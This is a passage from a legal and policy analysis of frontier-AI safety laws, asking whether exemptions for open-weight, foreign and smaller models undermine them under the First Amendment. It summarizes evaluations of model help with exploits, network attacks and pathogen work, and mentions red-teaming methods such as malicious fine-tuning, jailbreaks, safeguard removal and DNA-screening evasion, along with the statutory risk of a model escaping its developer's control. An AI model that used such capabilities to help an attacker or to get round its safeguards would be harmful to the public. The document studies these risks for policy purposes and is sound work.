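The findings do not explain why the thresholds are 10^26 operations and $500 million. Part of the reason appears in a section that requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also try to keep the "large" category aimed at "well-resourced" developers. These are sensible reasons to choose numbers that are easy to check and to give the most expensive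 duties to companies that can afford them. But they do not show that a model just above either threshold is more dangerous than one just below it.

A challenger would also look at how the bill changed. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened it after the technology industry lobbied them. Lobbying alone is not evidence of pretext, since companies lobby against most laws that cost them money. It would help a challenger more if it showed that legislators had drawn a line to protect a favored company.

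### Information available from other sources

The Act's main duties concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

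The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model". If a chatbot explains how a toxin damages cells, and a search engine finds the same explanation in an online textbook, the chatbot's developer does not have to treat that explanation as a catastrophic risk. This exclusion largely answers the objection that California regulates chatbots but not search engines.

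The exclusion does not answer the same objection about open-weight models. An open-weight model of this kind is a foundation model, even if it is too small to be a frontier model, so a developer cannot discount a risk by arguing that people could get the same help from a model they download. The legislature did not explain this choice, but a plausible reason is that if other models counted, each developer could point to its competitors' products and nobody would have to assess the risk. Still, the wording suggests that lawmakers realized other models might supply the same information, and they left the smaller ones unregulated anyway.

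Some cases are harder to classify. A dozen scientific papers may contain every step of a procedure without being "substantially similar" to a chatbot's organized instructions. This resembles Judge Warren's distinction in the hydrogen bomb case between scattered facts and a comprehensive account. A search engine's AI-written summary probably comes from a foundation model, even though the pages it summarizes do not. And if someone posts a chatbot's dangerous answer on an ordinary website, the information would count as publicly accessible from another source under a literal reading of the Act. A court might resist that reading, because a single leak would then take the risk outside the Act's definition.

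The definition also counts only harm from incidents involving a frontier model, so an attack that killed 60 people with help from a smaller model would not qualify, even though the harm would be the same. If California relied on this definition to argue that smaller models cause no comparable harm, it would be open to Justice Scalia's complaint in *Williams-Yulee* about a state that adjusts its interest to fit the gaps in its rule.

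### New York's amended RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Summaries of the Act written before the amendments can therefore be misleading.

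New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, applied to models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that it also covered certain models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" if their computing costs exceeded $5 million. That provision would have covered some cheaper substitutes. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops that provision and adopts California's compute threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk, including the exclusion for publicly accessible information.

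The duties are also mostly the same, but New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Penalties for large frontier developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the earlier limits were $10 million and $30 million.

New York also comes slightly closer than California to setting a condition on releasing models. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running the program. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and is not an application for approval of the model. A court would probably view this as registration, though an order to stop operating a model because its developer had not registered would burden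 speech more than a fine for a late report.

The law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, as well as the Empire AI research consortium. Challengers could use these exemptions to argue that the law is underinclusive, although the state could reasonably respond that academic research creates different risks from a public product.

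New York gave weaker reasons than California for leaving out smaller developers. In its findings, the state wrote that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but it omitted California's statements about sparing smaller companies and perhaps regulating them later. In her memorandum on the original bill, Hochul complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her complaint helps explain why she wanted a clearer definition, but not why the state should stop covering cheaper models with similar abilities. When she signed the final version, she spoke of "holding the biggest developers accountable" (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*). To defend the law, the state would want a better explanation of why the biggest developers are the most dangerous.

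### Federal testing and open-weight models

The federal approach covers models based on what they can do. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other trusted partners. The order says that these provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing or any requirement for approval before release.

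A threshold based on tests of a model's abilities is, in principle, easier to defend against a charge of underinclusiveness than one based on revenue. It measures something close to the danger, and it would not exempt a small company with a very capable model. But the order's test concerns cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping with biological weapons and mediocre at hacking might not count as a covered model.

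The order does not mention open weights, and the agencies' finished framework is secret. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the framework apparently excludes open-weight models from both Chinese and American companies. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models were covered. A court therefore could not yet check the reported exclusion against the framework's text.

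MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested that the government would restrict Chinese open-weight models, and the two groups resisted this by arguing that open models promote competition and let businesses adapt AI to their own needs. These are good reasons not to ban such models but weaker reasons not to test them, and neither is evidence that open models are less dangerous.

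Another argument for the exclusion is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone who downloads the model can remove them, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning the model. He gives the example of Meta, which tested a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, and plans to release the weights of its successor. He sees no reason to excuse the successor from the same testing just because its weights will be public. He is right at least about tests for dangerous capabilities, since they can show what a model will be able to do after someone removes its safeguards.

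The government may also doubt its legal power. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left it little room to regulate open-weight models. Such doubts would be a more respectable reason for a gap than lobbying, but without a published framework nobody can tell whether they contributed to the gap.

A developer challenging the testing program would first have to show that the government had compelled it to do something. That might be easier than the word "voluntary" suggests, because of what happened to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

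### The export order against Anthropic

On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. The Brennan Center (2026) describes this as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Conner reports that the models returned on July 1. In the meantime, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that the threat of similar treatment makes the testing program voluntary in name only.

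Unlike the state laws, the export order stopped people from using a model. It also had the narrowest coverage of any of these measures, since it applied to only one developer. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release, and acted after Amazon apparently reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Export law didn't supply a threshold either. A Biden administration rule would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

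If a court treated such an order as a restriction on speech, the charge of pretext would be more serious than it is against SB 53. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and the administration was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may still have been legitimate. But in the TikTok case, the government could cite years of investigation and negotiation. A single report of a jailbreak would be a much weaker basis for singling out one company, especially if competitors' models had similar flaws.

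The order might still face only intermediate scrutiny, since the trial judge in *Defense Distributed* treated export rules on gun files as content-neutral. Even then, the government would need a sensible reason for its choice. Export controls also have limited power over models that are already public. Khawam (2026) says in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can work only at the right chokepoints.

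### The House draft

Congress has considered a national standard to replace state laws on how companies develop AI models. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would override those state laws for three years. It would also require large frontier developers to write and follow plans for addressing risks before they release new models, and to report critical safety incidents to a federal center.

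The draft uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), so it would preserve the gap for smaller companies. Its frontier provisions borrow heavily from the state laws and would expire after three years, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, justified the bill as an alternative to "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", which is a reason to have a single rule but doesn't explain which developers it should cover.

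In July, lawmakers introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By September 17, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### What each measure reaches

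The table compares the two state laws with the two federal measures of 2026. It describes what their texts appear to cover, not how easily officials could enforce them.

| | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | Federal testing program | June export order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Basic duties, if it trains a frontier model | Basic duties, if it trains a frontier model | Possibly; the executive order sets no size limit | No |
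| Model at or below 10^26 operations | No | No | Possibly, if its cyber abilities are strong enough | Only the two Anthropic models, whatever their compute |
| Foreign laboratory serving local users | Yes, if it trains a frontier model | Yes, if it trains a frontier model | Unclear, but reportedly not for open-weight models | No |
| Third party hosting downloaded weights | No | Probably not | Reportedly not | No |
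| Ordinary search engine | No | No | No | No |

Neither state law exempts foreign companies. A Chinese laboratory that trained a model above the compute threshold and offered it to New Yorkers would have the same legal duties as an American one. The Child Online Protection Act, by contrast, did not apply to foreign websites. But New York might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no money or staff in the United States, and a court assessing the law's effect would probably take that into account.

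The laws also cover open-weight releases above the threshold. Both define deploying a model to include making it available to others for "use, modification, copying", which describes publishing its weights. But after release, a company that hosts a downloaded copy is not a frontier developer, because it did not train the model. Someone who removes the model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning is probably not one either, because the definition depends on how much computing power that person used. New York's filing section penalizes "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, but it never defines "large frontier model", and the duty to file applies only to large frontier developers.

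### Is a developer's size a good measure of danger?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the best-developed case for regulating companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier rules to large businesses developing the most powerful systems, which they might identify by annual spending on AI research or computing power. They argue that many of the relevant risks come from what a company does, not from the properties of any one model. For example, a company might fail to protect its algorithmic secrets or to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

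They also think training compute is an increasingly poor measure of what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more time reasoning, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed later that month. The computing power a model uses while answering can matter as much as the power used to train it, but a training threshold ignores the computing power used while answering.

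Even measuring training compute is difficult. Developers use some models to generate training data for others, and they sometimes restart a failed run from an earlier point. Lawmakers must decide whether to count that computing power, and different states may decide differently. A company might also design a model to stay just under the limit. But as computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold eventually covers models that are no longer near the frontier, which distracts regulators from the most worrying ones.

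SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine the two approaches. A company must cross the compute threshold before its revenue matters, and most duties then apply only to its frontier models. So even a large frontier developer could apparently release a small but very capable model without publishing a release report. California's whistleblower rules are broader. They protect certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks from any foundation model, including a small one.

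The revenue threshold has a different weakness. A new laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very powerful model without counting as "large," because it had few sales. A threshold based on research spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would be much better at identifying that laboratory. But no measure of company size would identify someone running a dangerous model that another company developed and published.

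Leaving out smaller developers matters more for some duties than for others. A state has good reason to require detailed risk reports mainly from companies that can afford to write them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier rules should, for now, primarily help the public and the government learn about emerging risks. A size threshold is much harder to defend for a rule about dangerous answers, because a recipe for a pathogen is just as dangerous from a company with $400 million in revenue as from one with $600 million. The account-holder threshold in the Louisiana social media law had a similar weakness.

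California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on updating the state's thresholds by January 1, 2027, taking into account recent evidence and the views of companies, academics and the open-source community. The department can only advise, so a mistaken threshold would stay in force until the legislature changed it. If the department reported that models below the threshold had become dangerous and lawmakers did nothing, the state would find it much harder to argue that it was dealing with the most urgent risks first.

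## How close are the substitutes to frontier models?

California's lawmakers assumed that models behind the frontier are not yet dangerous enough to regulate. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption by comparing frontier models with downloadable models, Chinese models and ordinary internet searches. The gap between frontier models and these substitutes is small for science exam questions and large for the hardest kinds of hacking. For biological weapons, there is too little public evidence for a clear answer.

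### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of existing technology. They concluded that research at the time could not show how large this added risk was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar definition, but its baseline includes existing AI models as well as other technologies.

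That difference in the baseline can determine how much risk a frontier model appears to add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every 1,000 people who try to learn a dangerous laboratory technique, 10 succeed with a search engine, 28 with an open-weight model and 30 with a frontier chatbot. The chatbot adds 20 successes compared with the search engine, but only two compared with the open-weight model. SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information comes close to making the search engine the baseline.

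Researchers developed the idea to help companies decide whether to publish a model's weights, so they usually ask what an open model adds to closed ones, whose weights are private. A frontier developer challenging a safety rule would instead ask what its closed model adds to the open ones.

Marginal risk can be misleading when several good sources exist. If two models give equally useful help, each adds almost nothing to what the other offers, though either may add a great deal to what a textbook offers. The baseline also rises with every release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem, because many small additions can add up to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted at the start. It recommends setting a tolerable level of risk first and measuring each addition against it.

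### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI used two baselines when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone modified it to cause harm. They trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and gave it a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system.

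The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that fell below the "High" level on the company's risk scale. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have raised biological capabilities marginally, but not substantially. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, on most of the biology tests.

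One result suggests that open models were already close to closed ones in troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written instructions tend to leave out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of these skills. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

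OpenAI had a stake in these findings, which contributed to its decision to release the model, and they are now more than a year old. But OpenAI was right to test a modified version, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. It would have learned little about what a determined person could get from the model by testing only whether the original version refused requests.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used a newer baseline, comparing Meta's Code World Model with gpt-oss-120b and two other open models. It found that Meta's model performed at or below their level on chemical and biological tests, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. That is a sensible reason to release one more model, but it doesn't show that the four models' level of capability was safe. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*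 (2026) raises the related objection that a comparison on the day of release cannot settle how much harm a model might eventually cause.

### How many months behind?

Evaluators often express the gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model does now. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index of overall capability from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

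The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a larger gap. In May, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model appeared to match American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek estimated the lag at three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

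CAISI's figure is probably the better guide to how such a model handles unfamiliar work. A company can pick the tests that make its model look best, while CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind frontier models at hacking. An October entry in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings, puts the same lag at six to seven months.

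| Evaluator | What it measured | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall capability of the best open-weight models | 4 months on average | May 2026 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months | May 2026 |
| UK AISI | Hacking by two leading open-weight models | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking by the best open-weight model | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

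These figures do not show a steady trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag has risen slightly since October 2025, when it was about three months. UK AISI's estimate for hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since fallen. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives a range of 6 to 12 months, which relies on research from 2024 and 2025 and now looks somewhat too long.

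The lag also applies to most models an American could get from a foreign developer. The leading open-weight models come largely from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, so a foreign substitute is often also a downloadable one.

### Hacking by Chinese models

An average score can hide a large gap on the task that matters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview scored 92.9, a difference within the margin of error. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2.

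ExploitBench measures how well a model can write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must work out how to attack the vulnerable copy. It earns partial credit for lesser results, such as crashing the program. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine.

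In July, UK AISI and CAISI gave the same test to Kimi K3, a new Moonshot AI model that did better than GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

The two institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models in earlier tests finished it in six and seven.

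UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way into the network. The simulation used for testing was easier than most real targets because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, a downloadable model that succeeds once in ten attempts could be useful to a criminal who can afford to try many times. UK AISI found that such an attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

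These tests probably overstate how much more help an ordinary criminal could get from a closed model than from Kimi K3. Evaluators switched off the closed models' outer layer of safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. A criminal may therefore have to choose between a more capable model that often refuses and a less capable one that rarely does. The closed model's refusal rate depends partly on the safety rules its developer has to follow.

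### What downloadable models know about pathogens

The fullest recent results in biology come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). The company tested 13 open-weight models, including its own new model, Beam, and several leading Chinese models. One test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, has 100 questions about practical laboratory work with pathogens that experts consider possible weapons. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

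All 13 models scored between 48 and 61 percent. According to SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, a score of 31 percent beats the median expert answering questions in their own area. The models also did well on a computer-based task of dividing a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and reassemble. Eleven solved all ten examples at least once in three attempts. The models were less reliable at altering a sequence so that DNA suppliers' safety screening would miss it. The best model averaged 46 percent on that task, and Beam averaged 28 percent.

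Anyone who can run one of these models thus seems to have access to enough knowledge to outscore most experts on a written test. But Reflection AI did not test closed models or do laboratory work, so its results do not show how far ahead the frontier is in biology, or whether a person could turn the answers into a working pathogen.

The companies' own risk ratings cannot fill that gap, because each company uses its own scale and its ratings may reflect its standards as much as its models. Anthropic's safety measures for its closed model Opus 4.8 reflect evidence that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons, according to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of when models refuse biological questions. OpenAI classifies GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry. Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on the risk of biological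 weapons as "Limited", even though Beam had the highest score on the pathogen test.

Government evaluators at CAISI measured how willing models were to answer sensitive biological questions, but did not check whether the answers were correct. They found that GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models they tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

### Trials against internet access alone

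Researchers have compared AI models with search engines in trials where some people had only the internet and others also had an AI model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to choose their own materials and methods without being taught how. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

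The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because much laboratory work is easier to learn by watching.

AI may still have helped. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was from 0.74, a modest hindrance, to 2.62, a large benefit. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had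 only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results are very different for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, sometimes giving them many hours for a single problem. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one task each, either with or without AI. Access to 2025 models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 raised accuracy a little more than threefold, from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, which is a ratio of odds.

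AI made no clear difference on one long virology exercise, where the AI group scored 53 percent and the internet group 58. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they had given participants the key scientific paper, so the task required reading rather than searching. The exercise had other flaws, including incomplete instructions. But if their explanation is right, much of an AI model's advantage over a search engine comes from finding and assembling scattered material, the same work that Judge Warren thought made the hydrogen bomb article dangerous.

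Almost 90 percent of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The closed models of 2025 therefore did not reliably refuse this kind of request, and stricter refusals might have made more difference than one would expect from the developers' policies.

A third trial was too small to be conclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to insert a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people who had OpenAI's o1 model finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Staff helped people who got stuck, and the paper gives inconsistent totals for the internet group's second attempt.

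Together, the trials suggest that a search engine is a poor substitute for an AI model when someone needs to answer difficult technical questions. The evidence is much less clear for getting an experiment to work. Zhang et al. and Hong et al. also blocked the AI-written summaries that search engines now show, so the "internet alone" in their trials was a weaker tool than an ordinary search page is today.

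All the models in these trials are now more than a year old. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to Hong and colleagues' participants only in the last weeks of the trial. Today's frontier models would probably help novices more, and today's downloadable models might too. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 147 for o3 and 143 for Claude Opus 4, although the margins of error overlap. When Zhang and colleagues gave an earlier version of the pathogen test to AI models working alone, the models averaged 41 percent, lower than any open-weight model in Reflection AI's results. People can probably now download a model with whatever advantage those closed models had over a search engine in 2025.

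### Which capabilities are still scarce?

Even if the lag never changes, the newest capabilities stay scarce. Suppose open-weight models always trail closed models by six months, and a closed model first becomes able to break into a certain kind of system in January. Attackers who need an AI model for this must use a closed one until July, and by then closed models may be able to do something harder. UK AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers can get similar help without safeguards.

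A lag in months is also a poor measure of the size of the gap, because progress is uneven. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had observed. UK AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on open-weight models that matched closed models released before those jumps, and it warned that future open models might not match the jumps on the same schedule. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the American lead may be growing, as companies use AI to speed up development of the next models.

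Access to a model also doesn't guarantee that people can use it well. Beam has about 501 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on specialized chips in the cloud. Hardware is a limited obstacle, since people can rent such computers, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year. Many people may also never look for the best substitute. In the month after Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of Kimi K3, people downloaded it less than 5 percent as often as they had downloaded gpt-oss in its first month, according to CAISI. But download counts reflect ordinary users, and a person planning an attack has more reason to look for the best model.

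A finding about what open-weight models cannot do may be out of date within a few months. Three months after Kimi K3 failed to achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws in Chrome's software, Epoch AI reported that another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could attack the Firefox browser. The model worked backward from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and produced working one-click exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The two tests used different browsers and methods, so they suggest rapid progress but do not measure it precisely.

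By late 2026, expert-level answers to written questions about laboratory work seemed to be widely available, as did some ability to attack weakly defended networks. The most reliable hacking still came mainly from closed models, which were probably about half a year ahead. Practical laboratory skill was also scarce, since even the closed models of mid-2025 did little to help novices acquire it. The largest uncertainty is how much a closed frontier model could help with a biological weapon today. Public evidence shows that open-weight models contain a great deal of knowledge about dangerous pathogens, but it does not include a recent test comparing them with the best closed models.

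## Do rules on some frontier developers fail the direct-link requirement?

A developer challenging a safety rule would try to show that any lead frontier models have over their substitutes is small or won't last. Its full argument would go like this:

1. The rule restricts protected speech because of its content, so it must pass strict scrutiny.
2. Open-weight models, foreign models and search engines cause comparable harm.
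3. The rule does not cover them.
4. The rule therefore does not prevent the harm, and its gaps suggest that the state's declared purpose is not sincere.

This argument mainly challenges the link to remedy, but it could also weaken the link to harm. If an attacker would have succeeded just as easily with a downloaded model, the chatbot's help made no difference to the victims.

As of early December 2026, no known ruling or brief applies this argument to a safety rule for frontier developers, so any answer is an inference from the older speech cases and from disputes about other AI laws.

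### Gaps in other AI laws

Companies and officials have attacked exemptions in several AI laws, mostly arguing that the exemptions show bias rather than that they make the laws ineffective. California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, exempts models for network security, aircraft operations and national security. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes these exemptions as proxies for viewpoint discrimination, because developers may keep the data behind a military model secret but not the data behind a creative-writing model.

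xAI came closer to attacking the link to remedy when it argued that the law would do little for consumers. They care how a model performs, it said, and the real beneficiaries would be its competitors. In the excerpts published by The Volokh Conspiracy, Judge Bernal answered that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of the information. He added that evidence might later show the summaries to be of limited use.

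xAI has also sued Colorado over a law against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as lending and hiring. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, its complaint calls developing a model an "expressive act". The Justice Department took xAI's side and criticized the law's exception for algorithms designed to advance diversity or redress historic discrimination. An exception like that, which depends on the idea an algorithm promotes, is much better evidence of pretext than a threshold based on computing power.

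The closest dispute to one about dangerous answers comes from Minnesota, which banned AI "nudification" in 2026. The law makes companies liable if they let people create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original picture did not. MPR News (2026) reported that the law exempts cases that require technical or artistic skill. Someone who can make the same fake by hand might therefore fall outside the ban, although the victim would suffer the same injury.

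Minnesota has a good explanation for that gap. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes a victim who told lawmakers that a 12-year-old could make such an image of a classmate while walking between classes. It also cites an estimate that more than 24 million people used these apps in one month. Because the apps are so easy to use, far more people can do the harm. A state that restricted chatbots but not search engines could make the same argument if it had similar evidence.

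The courts have not yet said whether they accept Minnesota's reasoning. On September 4, a federal trial judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm, but he did not decide the First Amendment question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). An appeals court suspended the law on October 2 in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects the case to clarify some of the limits on regulating AI.

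### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

The argument depends on a court finding that the rule restricts protected speech. Salib gives the fullest version of the state's reply in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that an AI model's output does not communicate anything from a person with First Amendment rights. The model has no such rights, and the user asks a question to get something other than their own thoughts. Salib would still give some protection to people who read the outputs, but under tests that are easier for the state to pass. He warns that if outputs count as protected speech, the most effective safety laws would be hard to defend in court.

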